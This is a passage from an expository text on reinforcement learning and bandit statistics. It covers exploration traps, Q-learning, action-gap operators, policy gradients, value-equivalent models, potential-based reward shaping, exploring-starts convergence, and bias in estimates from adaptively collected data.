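where $R_t$ is the payoff at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Under the best policy, the action values are $q^*(s,a)$. A chooser who knew them could act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state, so they take the place of the true average payoffs in a bandit problem.

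Unlike those averages, an action's value depends on what the chooser does later. If a road leads to two crossings, one with a payoff of 8 and the other 4, a courier who always takes the worse crossing will correctly find that the road yields 4. The same road yields 8 to a courier who takes the better crossing.

### A harmless error and a hidden route

Suppose a courier leaves the depot every morning by one of two roads. The harbour road leads to a ferry and a bridge, and the hill road leads to a tunnel and a mountain pass. The courier earns nothing for taking either road, and the payment for any given crossing never changes.

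| Place | Action | True value | Courier's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | harbour road | 10 | 10 |
| Depot | hill road | 8 | 5 |
| Harbour | ferry | 10 | 10 |
| Harbour | bridge | 6 | 1 |
| Hills | tunnel | 8 | 2 |
| Hills | pass | 4 | 5 |

A greedy courier takes the best route every day, which is the harbour road and then the ferry. The estimates for the tunnel and the pass are in the wrong order, so a courier who took the hill road would choose the pass and get 4 instead of 8. This error does no harm because the greedy courier never takes the hill road. Both estimates only have to stay below 10, so that the hill road looks worse than the harbour road.

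Now suppose the tunnel really pays 15. The courier still takes the ferry and gets 10, as expected, which is 5 less than the best route would pay. The courier's daily record looks the same as in the harmless case. Trying the hill road once might not help, because the courier would then take the pass, get 4 and rate the hill road even lower. To find the tunnel, the courier has to choose the hill road and then the tunnel, even though both look worse than the alternatives.

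Longer routes are much harder to find by chance. Suppose a route has 10 steps, and at each step one of two actions leads onwards and the other leads back to the start. A chooser who picks at random completes the route in one attempt out of 1,024. If the estimates favour the wrong action at every step, and the chooser departs from them with probability 0.1, the chance falls to 1 in 10 billion. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that random exploration can take exponentially long, whereas methods that deliberately encourage visits to new states are provably efficient. Like upper confidence bounds, these methods can favour actions that have been tried only a few times, but they also have to plan how to reach the states where those actions are available.

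A controller can miss a useful action that is always available. *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang, 2021) describes a system with two controls, where the aim is to end near zero without too much effort. If a greedy controller initially estimates that the second control has no effect, it never uses that control and so never corrects the estimate. Suppose both controls actually have an effect of 1, and the system starts at 1 and runs for one unit of time with noise of variance 1. Even after learning the first control's effect exactly, the greedy controller has an average cost of 1.19, compared with 0.88 for the best policy. Szpruch and colleagues reserve some episodes for exploration, which keeps regret to about the square root of the number of episodes when costs are smooth enough.

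### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the best action values without first modelling how actions lead from state to state. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving payoff $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the chooser changes one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the sum of the payoff just received and the discounted value of the action that looks best in the next state.

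Suppose all the courier's estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 1/2 and there is no discounting. The courier takes the harbour road and then the ferry each day. After the first day, the ferry's estimate is 5, but the harbour road's is still 0 because the ferry's estimate was 0 when the courier reached the harbour. Each day, a payoff can affect estimates only one step further back, so the harbour road's estimate starts to rise on the second day. The ferry's estimate is then 7.5 and the harbour road's is 2.5, and after the third day they are 8.75 and 5.

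The update uses the highest estimate in the next state, whichever action the chooser takes there, so a courier who tries the bridge as an experiment doesn't lower the estimate for the harbour road. This lets a chooser learn the best policy while following a more exploratory one.

With a finite number of states and actions, bounded payoffs and a discount factor below one, the estimates converge to $q^*$ with probability 1 if two conditions hold. The chooser must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each state-action pair must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. These conditions are sufficient but often stricter than necessary for choosing the best action. If the ferry is best, the courier doesn't need the exact values of the bridge, the tunnel and the pass, which the estimates also converge to. But a courier who has no other knowledge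 and never tries the tunnel can't rule out that its payoff is 15. A courier who knew that no crossing has a payoff above 10 could safely take the ferry forever.

### Values that are wrong on purpose

In a single choice, estimates within $e$ of the truth limit the loss to $2e$. Over many steps, a greedy chooser whose estimates are all within $e$ of $q^*$ can lose up to $2e$ at each step, so the limit on the total discounted loss is

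$$2e\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, this is $200e$. The danger is greatest when a single action matters little but the chooser repeats it many times.

Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate this with an endless supply of cake. Eating cake gives a reward of 1 but has an even chance of leading to an inescapable bad state. Abstaining gives no reward and changes nothing. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the bad state is worth −2.24. Eating once and then abstaining forever is worth about −0.01, so $q^*$ for eating is only 0.01 below the value of abstaining. But if a small error reverses the order of these two values, the chooser will eat at every opportunity, which is worth about −0.018.

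Bellemare and colleagues therefore change the update so that inferior actions look worse than they are. In one version, if an action leads back to the same state, the chooser assumes it will take the same action again. The estimate for eating then settles at −0.018 instead of −0.01, and the best action keeps its correct value of 0.

They prove that much larger distortions are safe. Let $\mathcal{T}Q(s,a)$ be the average target of the ordinary Q-learning update. A different update $\mathcal{T}'$ still leads to the best policy if there is a number $\kappa$, at least 0 and below 1, for which it always satisfies

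$$\mathcal{T}Q(s,a) - \kappa\left[\max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\right] \;\le\; \mathcal{T}'Q(s,a) \;\le\; \mathcal{T}Q(s,a).$$

Advantage learning, which Bellemare and colleagues adapted from Baird, uses the lower limit. This multiplies the final gap between the best action and each inferior one by $1/(1-\kappa)$. With $\kappa = 0.9$, the estimate for eating cake settles at −0.1, ten times its true value. An update may temporarily reduce the estimate for the best action too, but the theorem ensures that it recovers.

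Another permitted rule, the "lazy" operator, leaves an estimate unchanged if the raised estimate would still be far enough below the best one. With $\kappa = 0.9$, the courier would leave the bridge's estimate at 1 as long as the new target was between 1 and 9.1. The true value is 6, so the estimate would stay at 1 forever, even if the courier crossed the bridge every week, because the rule discards evidence that can't affect the choice.

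The theorem assumes a separate entry for every state and action. In a large problem the chooser has to approximate the values, usually with a neural network, so changing one estimate also affects others. Bellemare and colleagues tested their rules in DQN, a program that learns to play Atari games by estimating action values with a neural network. They changed only the update rule. Over 60 games, advantage learning scored significantly better than the original on 37 and worse on one. The median improvement was 8.4 per cent and the average 27 per cent.

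Bellemare and colleagues also compared the values the programs assigned during a game of Space Invaders. The new rules produced wider gaps between actions and lower, more realistic estimates. The original rule tends to overestimate because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is biased upward, and passes that bias back to earlier actions. They suggest that wider gaps reduce this bias, which is strongest when the values are close together. If so, deliberately distorting the values of inferior actions made the estimates for the best ones more accurate. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) still evaluates new update rules by whether they preserve the best policy and widen the gaps.

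### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, as the gradient bandit does for a single choice. If $G_t$ is the total payoff from step $t$ onwards, the basic update to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\bigl(G_t - b(s_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

This makes an action more likely when the total that follows it exceeds the baseline $b(s_t)$, and less likely when the total is lower. The baseline is often an estimate of the state's value, but it doesn't have to be accurate.

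Suppose the courier is at the harbour and is equally likely to take the ferry, which has a payoff of 10, or the bridge, which has a payoff of 6. The table shows how much each outcome raises the courier's preference for the ferry relative to the bridge when the learning rate is 1.

| Baseline | Change after taking the ferry | Change after taking the bridge | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | −6 | +2 |
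| 3 | +7 | −3 | +2 |
| 8 (correct) | +2 | +2 | +2 |

A wrong baseline makes individual changes to the policy noisier but doesn't affect their average direction. But some methods save time by replacing part of $G_t$ with an estimate of later payoffs, and an error in that estimate can push the policy in the wrong direction.

A language model can learn from scored answers without a second network to estimate state values. Group relative policy optimisation, for example, needs the model to produce several answers to each question, and uses their average score as the baseline. If 2 out of 8 answers are right, the baseline is 0.25, so a right answer counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25, before any rescaling.

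Policy gradients still depend on what the chooser tries. Suppose the tunnel pays 15, but the courier takes it on only one in ten visits to the hills and otherwise takes the pass. The hill road then yields 5.1 on average, compared with 10 from the ferry. Updates at the depot therefore make the courier less likely to take the hill road, even though the best route starts there. The updates will favour the hill road only if the courier starts choosing the tunnel on more than 55 per cent of visits to the hills, and it has fewer chances to learn to do so as those visits become rarer.

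### Models that predict only values

A chooser can also learn a model of where each action leads and use it to plan. The usual approach is to train the model to predict the next state as accurately as possible. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) instead propose training it to give the right results in the calculations used for planning.

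For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 6 or a state worth 10. A model in which the action always leads to a state worth 8 never predicts the right state, but it gives the correct average value, so it is value equivalent to the true model for these state values. If the second state were worth 14 instead of 10, the true average would rise to 10, and the false model might no longer match it.

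More precisely, two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if, for each policy $\pi$ and function $v$ in those sets, they agree on

$$E\left[r + \gamma v(s')\right],$$

the average immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the next state. Take a problem with 100 states and 4 actions. A complete model of its transitions contains 39,600 free numbers, since each of the 400 pairs of state and action has 100 probabilities that must add up to 1. Matching the averages of ten functions imposes about 4,000 equations, which leaves most of those numbers undetermined. If the model must match every possible function under every policy, only the true model is left.

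In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues show that a model can give the correct value of every policy and still be wrong about what will happen next. It might, for instance, predict the wrong background in a video game. Any policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in reality. The model only needs correct values for policies that never choose at random, but it needs them for all such policies, because any one left out could be the best. The courier has eight of these policies, one for each combination of choices at the depot, the harbour and the hills, so a model would have to give the correct values of all eight, including the bad ones.

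Focusing on values is most useful when the model can't represent everything. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues collected data by acting at random, then fitted models of limited capacity either for value equivalence or to predict transitions. In two small grid problems and a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the models fitted for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when capacity was tight. Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model. In the 2021 paper, adjusting MuZero's training accordingly produced a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

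### Extra payoffs that leave the best policy alone

When useful payoffs come only at the end of a long task, a designer may add smaller ones along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can easily change the best policy. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a bicycle that has to pass through four places in a row to reach a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, except the last, which has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, going forward gains 2 and going back loses 1, so the rider can gain 1 per round trip forever without reaching the goal. In a more realistic bicycle simulation from 1998, the learner was rewarded for heading towards the goal, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

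Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a form of extra payoff that avoids this. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the payoff for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 for a move forward but take away 3 for a move back. A round trip now loses 2, as it did originally.

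Over a whole course of action, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. Only the starting potential remains, so each action value becomes

$$q^*_{\text{new}}(s,a) = q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The shift is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't change how the actions rank. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further knowledge of the problem, no other form of extra payoff is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

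If a task ends after a finite number of steps, the final potential may not cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the potential must therefore be zero in every state where the task can end. Suppose the courier's trip ends on the far side of each crossing, and a designer assigns a potential of 6 to the end of the bridge and 0 to the end of the ferry. The bridge's payoff would then appear to be 2 higher than the ferry's, when it is actually 4 lower.

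*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a Q-learner with these extra payoffs behaves exactly like one without them that adds $\Phi(s)$ to its starting estimates. Given the same experiences, both learners change their estimates by the same amounts, and any rule that depends only on the differences between the estimates for a state's actions gives the same choices. Shaping therefore affects how fast the chooser learns, not what it should eventually do. In a problem without randomness, estimates that start too low can make the search for a goal take exponentially long, while optimistic ones keep it within a polynomial limit. If the potential equals the true value of each state, every state is worth zero in the problem with the extra payoffs, which makes learning easy.

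The guarantee also covers potentials that change over time, but not every extension of the idea. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports a 2022 finding that a 2015 method, which turns any extra payoff into a potential that also depends on the action, can change the best policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examines when the guarantees still hold in deep reinforcement learning, where programs reuse stored experience and rescale payoffs. Researchers still don't know how fast a designer can change the extra payoffs without destabilising learning.

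### When trying everything isn't enough

In a bandit problem, trying every option infinitely often makes each option's average payoff converge to its true value. This can fail in problems with many steps, because the policy that produces the payoffs keeps changing.

Monte Carlo learning with exploring starts is one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods. The learner starts each episode from a state and action, chosen so that every pair always has some chance of selection. It then follows the greedy policy to the end of the episode and averages the total payoff into its estimate for the starting pair. Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the method's convergence "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning."

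*Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) constructs an example in which the method usually fails. Three states form a circle. In each, "move" gives a reward of 1 and leads to the next state, while "stay" gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.9, and each action has a 10 per cent chance of ending the episode. Always moving is the best policy, with a value of about 5.3 from any state. Nine in ten episodes start from a state-action pair chosen by a rule that depends on the current estimates, and the rest from a pair chosen uniformly at random. From one set of initial estimates, 99.6 per cent of runs ended with the estimates settled at about 1.6 for both actions in every state.

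The learner often reaches the best policy in these runs but doesn't keep it. Suppose both estimates are near 1.6 and the current policy is always to move. The estimate for "move" should rise towards 5.3 and the estimate for "stay" towards 4.3. But the learner has tried "move" more often, so that estimate changes more slowly. If "move" has 2,000 recorded results and "stay" has 1,000, one more typical result for each raises their averages by 0.0018 and 0.0026 respectively. The estimate for "stay" therefore overtakes the estimate for "move", and the policy gets worse.

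Oliviers and Vinnicombe correct this by dividing the learning rate by the probability of starting with that action in that state. If the learner starts with one action 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, it makes each update to the second nine times as strong. On average, the estimates for both actions then respond at the same rate. Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that, under standard conditions on the learning rates, the estimates converge to $q^*$. The learner doesn't need to know how often episodes start in each state. That would be impractical in chess, which has about $10^{45}$ positions but only tens of legal moves in most of them. The proof builds on *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026), which shows that equal updates within each state are enough for convergence, even if some states get many more updates than others.

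The proof covers only the version that updates the first state and action of each episode. Another version updates every state-action pair the first time it appears in an episode. To test this version, Oliviers and Vinnicombe built a circle of 13 states and simulated 40,000 runs of a billion steps. As the number of results initially recorded for each "stay" action rose from 3,000 to 12,000, the share of runs that escaped the trap fell from about 19 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Eight runs that started with 100,000 such results were still trapped after a trillion steps. The simulations are strong evidence, but not proof, that this version can fail permanently.

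Oliviers and Vinnicombe designed the artificial starting rules in these examples to keep the learner in the trap. The version that updates only the starting pair converges if episodes start uniformly from all pairs and every estimate uses the same learning rate. Wang and Ross (2020), in *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm*, prove convergence for problems in which an optimal policy never revisits a state within an episode. These problems include blackjack and the courier's map.

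### Learning enough for any payoff function

A designer who is still adjusting the payoffs may want to explore once and then find a good policy for each new version of them. Jin and colleagues call this reward-free exploration. The learner explores without seeing any payoffs, and must then be able to find a nearly optimal policy for any payoff function without collecting more data.

Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $\epsilon$ the permitted loss per episode. Each step pays between 0 and 1, and the effects of an action may differ from step to step. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, give these minimum numbers of episodes:

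$$\text{one known payoff function: } \frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{any payoff function: } \frac{H^3S^2A}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Ridel and Cohen proved the second bound, and an earlier method matches it. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a permitted loss of 0.2, the formulas give 10 million episodes for one payoff function and 1 billion for any payoff function.

The extra factor of $S$ arises because a learner preparing for any payoff function has to estimate the probabilities of all the possible next states for each action, rather than just the average value of the next state. A later payoff function might depend on the probabilities it got wrong. After $n$ trials of an action, the error in a single average shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The combined error in 100 probabilities can be about ten times as large, and reducing it to the same level then takes 100 times as many trials.

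If the payoff function will come from a list that is fixed in advance and not too long, the leading term is the same as for one payoff function. Ridel and Cohen's method achieves this, but its bound also contains a second term, $H^4S^2A/\epsilon$, which in the example is larger than the leading term unless the permitted loss is below 0.001. With an earlier method, the leading term dominated only when the permitted loss was below about $10^{-11}$. The new method is a great improvement, but the saving still appears only when the designer wants very high accuracy.

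A learner can prepare for any payoff function without learning everything. Jin and colleagues' method ignores any state that no policy can reach at a given step with probability above $\epsilon/(2SH^2)$, which is 1 in 100,000 in the example. Even if the learner lost the largest possible payoff on every visit to an ignored state, these visits together would reduce its expected payoff by at most $\epsilon/2$ per episode.

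## Reading payoff estimates from an optimiser's record

A shop that has spent a year looking for its best price has a year of sales figures for the prices it tried. Someone may later want to reuse those figures, for example to choose a new price after costs have changed. The obvious estimate of an option's payoff, the average of its recorded payoffs, can be misleading even if every record is correct, because the chooser used those same payoffs to decide how often to try each option.

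Suppose an option succeeds half the time. The chooser tries it once, and tries it a second time only if the first trial succeeds.

| Results | Probability | Recorded average |
|---|---|---|
| failure | 1/2 | 0 |
| success, then failure | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| success, then success | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected average is 0.375, although the true payoff is 0.5. The trials themselves are fair, since the expected number of successes is 0.75 and the expected number of trials is 1.5, a ratio of 0.5. The average comes out low because a chooser who starts with a success carries on and may bring the average down, while one who starts with a failure stops before later trials can bring it up.

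### Why an option's average tends to be too low

The same thing happens under most of the usual rules, as Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved. After a fixed number of rounds, the expected average of any given option is at or below its true payoff if the rule meets two conditions:

- If the chooser would take an option with its current average, it would also take that option with a higher average from the same number of trials, other things being equal.
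- When the chooser doesn't take an option, that option's results have no effect on which of the others it takes.

With only two options, the first condition is enough. The greedy rule, upper confidence bounds and the common forms of Thompson sampling meet both conditions. The expected average equals the true payoff only if the number of times the chooser tries the option doesn't depend on that option's results.

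Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula. If $\hat\mu$ is the option's recorded average, $\mu$ its true payoff and $N$ its number of trials, then

$$E[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{E[N]}.$$

In the example, longer records tend to have higher averages. The covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of trials is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125.

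The formula also covers experiments that stop when the results reach a target, and in these the bias can be upward. If someone tries an option that succeeds half the time until its first success, longer records have lower averages, and the expected average is 0.69. Shin and colleagues show that a medical trial that stops once a treatment looks clearly better than the control tends to overestimate the treatment and underestimate the control.

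According to Shin and colleagues, Villar, Bowden and Wason found the downward bias in 2015 when they simulated clinical trials run with bandit rules. Nie and colleagues measured it in simulations of short experiments, which are common in biomedical research because each observation is expensive. The two options had true average payoffs of 1 and 0.75, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | Bias after 8 trials | Bias after 16 trials |
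|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.29 | −0.32 |
| Greedy, with one choice in ten at random | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| lil'UCB, a form of upper confidence bounds | −0.26 | −0.29 |

These biases are at least as large as the true difference between the options.

### Why the winner's average tends to be too high

The option that looks best is subject to an error in the opposite direction. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) points out that the estimate for the option with the highest estimate is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options all have a true payoff of 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average, and with ten such options it is 1.54. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulated figures confirms that the overestimate shrinks as the true payoffs move further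 apart.

Both errors can affect the same record. Take options A and B from the earlier examples, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. The chooser tries each once and gives a third trial to the option with the better result, or to A if they tie. A formula from Nie and colleagues gives expected averages of 0.54 for A and 0.45 for B, both too low. Yet the higher of the two averages has an expected value of 0.75, while the option that looks best has a true success rate of only about 0.57 on average. A's average is especially low in the runs where A had bad luck and the chooser dropped it, but in those runs B has the higher average. Readers of the record therefore need to be clear whether they want the payoff of a particular option or of whichever option had the highest average.

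A chooser may test options until one clearly wins and then report the winner's average payoff. Shin and colleagues prove that this average is too high in expectation when the chooser uses lil'UCB to find the best option. They leave open whether this holds for other such methods.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before comparing them. Suppose the true payoffs of options like these are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of 70 with a standard error of 10 should then come down to 60, halfway to the mean. An estimate of 68 with a standard error of 5 should come down only to about 64, so the adjustment changes which option looks best. The adjusted estimate of the winner already allows for luck, so it is right on average, but only if the assumed distribution is right.

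### Which errors disappear with more trials

If the chooser continues with the winner, new trials gradually correct the overestimate from the winner's lucky start but leave the other options' estimates uncorrected. After the unlucky start in which A fails once and B succeeds once, a greedy chooser's record will eventually make B look better by about 0.5, when it is actually worse by 0.1.

In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the greedy rule's estimates still had a bias of −0.20 after 1,000 rounds with two options, and −0.21 with five. When the chooser picked at random one time in ten, the bias almost vanished in long runs. Under lil'UCB, the bias in the best option's average soon faded, but the averages of inferior options could stay too low for a long time. Low-regret rules try those options only about as often as Lai and Robbins's bound requires, so their averages recover slowly.

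### Correcting the averages with choice probabilities

Correcting the averages later requires recording, during the experiment, the probability that the rule gave each option in each round. This record is useful only if the rule involves chance. Under Thompson sampling, the probabilities are usually strictly between 0 and 1, and the chooser can calculate or simulate them. The greedy rule and upper confidence bounds use chance only to break ties, so almost every probability is 0 or 1.

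#### Weighting by the inverse probability

If an option had a probability of 0.1 in some round and the chooser took it, that trial can stand for ten similar rounds, in nine of which the chooser would have taken something else. Inverse-probability weighting therefore divides each payoff by the probability of the choice that produced it. If $e_t(a)$ is the probability of taking option $a$ in round $t$, and $R_t$ is the payoff, the estimate after $T$ rounds is

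$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_t = a\}}{e_t(a)}\,R_t,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{a_t = a\}$ is 1 if the chooser took $a$ in that round and 0 otherwise. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes this weighting as standard. It removes the bias completely if the recorded probabilities are correct and never zero.

Weighting makes the estimate much noisier. It can't help in the opening example, because the chooser never returned after a failure. In the table's example, the chooser instead tries the option again with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. The table compares four estimates of the option's true payoff, which is 0.5. The typical error is the root-mean-square error.

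| Estimate | Expected value | Typical error | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.40 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Inverse-probability weights | 0.50 | 0.83 | 5 |
| The same, with a prediction of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 2.75 |
| The same, with stabilised weights | 0.44 | 0.46 | 1.32 |

The weighted estimate is right on average only because in one case out of 40 it equals 5, which is impossible for a success rate. Nie and colleagues found the same problem in larger simulations, where weighting raised the mean squared error to between 2.4 and 4 times that of the plain average.

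The third row adds a prediction of the payoff, made before the round. The estimate uses the prediction in every round, and applies the inverse weight only to the difference between the actual payoff and the prediction. In symbols, the score for a round with prediction $m_t$ is

$$\Gamma_t = m_t + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_t = a\}}{e_t(a)}\,(R_t - m_t).$$

Accurate predictions make the average of these scores less noisy, and even inaccurate ones don't bias it. The prediction of 0.5 happens to be exactly right here, so the improvement is larger than one could normally expect.

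#### Stabilising the weights

Even with good predictions, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how the experiment happened to go. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two identical options whose payoffs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The chooser picks evenly between them in the first half of the experiment, then picks the one with the higher average at half-time 90 per cent of the time. An option's weighted estimate has a variance of about $1.6/T$ if the option is ahead at half-time and $6/T$ if it is behind. The estimate's distribution is therefore a mixture of a narrow curve and a wide one, so confidence intervals based on a normal curve are unreliable.

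Hadad and colleagues therefore give less weight to the rounds in which the option was unlikely. Their estimate is $\sum h_t\Gamma_t / \sum h_t$. The simplest version, used in the last row of the table, sets $h_t = \sqrt{e_t(a)}$, so each round adds about the same amount to the variance of the weighted sum however the probabilities change. This weighting brings back some of the bias. In long experiments, that bias disappears and the error divided by its estimated standard error follows a standard normal distribution, even if the probabilities never settle.

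This requires the probability of choosing each option to stay above some multiple of $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below 1. A rule with the lowest possible regret lets the probabilities fall faster than that. The analyst must also fix the length of the experiment in advance.

Hadad and colleagues tested the estimates on three options, using Thompson sampling that gave each option a probability of at least $\tfrac13 t^{-0.7}$ at trial $t$. Weighting without stabilisation was unbiased but very inaccurate. Intervals from the stabilised estimates contained the truth about as often as they should, even when the gaps were large and the worst option received only about 50 of 100,000 trials. Plain averages often had smaller errors, particularly when the gaps were clear, but their usual intervals missed the truth far too often when the gaps were small or absent. The plain average may therefore be better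 when only a best guess is needed, but stabilised weights are the better choice when the uncertainty of the guess must also be reported.

#### Why a greedy record can't be repaired

After A's one failure, a greedy chooser takes A with probability 0 in every later round, so there are no later trials to weight. Hadad and colleagues discuss confidence sequences, which are intervals that are valid for any rule and at any stopping time if the analyst knows limits on the payoffs or their variance. Such an interval would be valid for A, but after a single trial it would cover most of the range from 0 to 1.

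Nie and colleagues tried two other remedies. One was data splitting, in which the chooser observes the selected option twice each time, using one observation to guide later choices and keeping the other for estimation. The reserved observations give unbiased averages, but the chooser still collects very few of them from a neglected option. After 1,000 rounds of the greedy rule, the mean squared error was still about 90 per cent of the plain averages' error with two options, and about 95 per cent with five.

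The second remedy is to find the true payoffs that best explain the results, given the choices the rule made. It removed at least 99 per cent of the greedy rule's bias after 1,000 rounds, but it requires the chooser to add random noise to the averages before comparing them. With the amount of noise in these simulations, a chooser who had correct estimates of 1 and 0.75 would take the better option only 56 per cent of the time. Such a chooser explores almost constantly, so the result doesn't show that the bias can be removed from a truly greedy chooser's record.

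### What accurate estimates cost

No correction can replace trials of the inferior options, and those trials lower the payoff. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2025), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, study the trade-off for someone who wants to estimate the difference between two payoffs, such as the effect of a treatment. They prove that for any rule and any method of estimation, there is some problem in which

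$$\text{expected error in the difference} \times \sqrt{\text{regret}} \;\ge\; c.$$

The constant $c$ doesn't depend on the number of rounds, provided that the gaps between payoffs don't shrink as the experiment gets longer, so halving the error means accepting about four times the regret. The error depends mainly on the number of trials of the worse option. It falls in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, while the regret grows in direct proportion to the number itself.

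For A and B over 10,000 rounds, with the number of trials of each fixed in advance, the figures are as follows.

| Trials of B | Regret | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 45 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.017 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.012 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.010 |

The first row shows roughly what a good low-regret rule would do. Its error is small enough to show that A is better, since the true difference is 0.1, but too large to tell whether the difference is nearer 0.07 or 0.13. Beyond 2,000 trials of B, the error falls more slowly because fewer trials are left for A. The proof in Simchi-Levi and Wang's online appendix gives a much weaker lower limit on the error than the table suggests. With a regret of 45, it rules out only expected errors below about 0.002.

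Simchi-Levi and Wang also designed a rule that achieves the best possible trade-off, apart from logarithmic factors. Once an option is clearly worse, the chooser continues to try it with a probability proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$. Raising $\alpha$ from near 0 to near 1 lowers regret but makes the estimates less accurate. In *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, Xie, Cao and Xu (2026) find a similar trade-off when the chooser takes several options at once. It is less severe if the chooser sees each option's payoff instead of only the total.

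#### Unpredictable numbers of trials

Low regret also makes it hard to know in advance how much data each option will get. Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026), in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, define a rule's instability as the standard deviation, across repeated runs, of the number of times it tries an option, taking the option for which this is largest. If $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ are the rule's worst-case regret and worst-case instability over $T$ rounds, then

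$$\mathcal{R}\,\mathcal{S} \ge C\,T^{3/2},$$

unless the regret is already a sizeable fraction of the largest possible. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the number of rounds or options. For 10,000 rounds, $T^{3/2}$ is a million. Leaving out the constant, a worst-case regret of 100 implies an instability of about 10,000, which means that an option could get most of the rounds in one run and very few in the next. A regret of 1,000 would allow the instability to fall to about 1,000.

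The problem is worst when options are nearly tied, because a chooser loses little by favouring either one and early luck can decide which gets most of the trials. *Bandit Allocational Instability* (2026) proves that rules with the best worst-case regret have this extreme variability whenever the gap to some inferior option is at most about $1/\sqrt T$.

Wang and colleagues reduce the instability by adding a bonus to each option's upper confidence bound. The bonus shrinks every time the chooser tries that option. They also use the lowest bound the option has had so far, so a lucky result can't raise the bound. Nearly tied options then get similar numbers of trials. A larger bonus makes these numbers more predictable but increases regret, and the product stays within a factor of about $\ln K$ of the minimum for $K$ options.

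A modest increase in regret may be enough for valid confidence intervals. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) shows that the numbers of trials cannot be predictable when regret is of order $\sqrt T$, but can be when this regret is multiplied by a power of $\ln T$. This is consistent with the bound from Wang and colleagues, which allows the variation in the number of trials to be as low as about $T/\ln T$ if regret is $\sqrt T \ln T$. As $T$ grows, that variation becomes a smaller fraction of $T$, though very slowly.

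### How many trials to reserve for estimation

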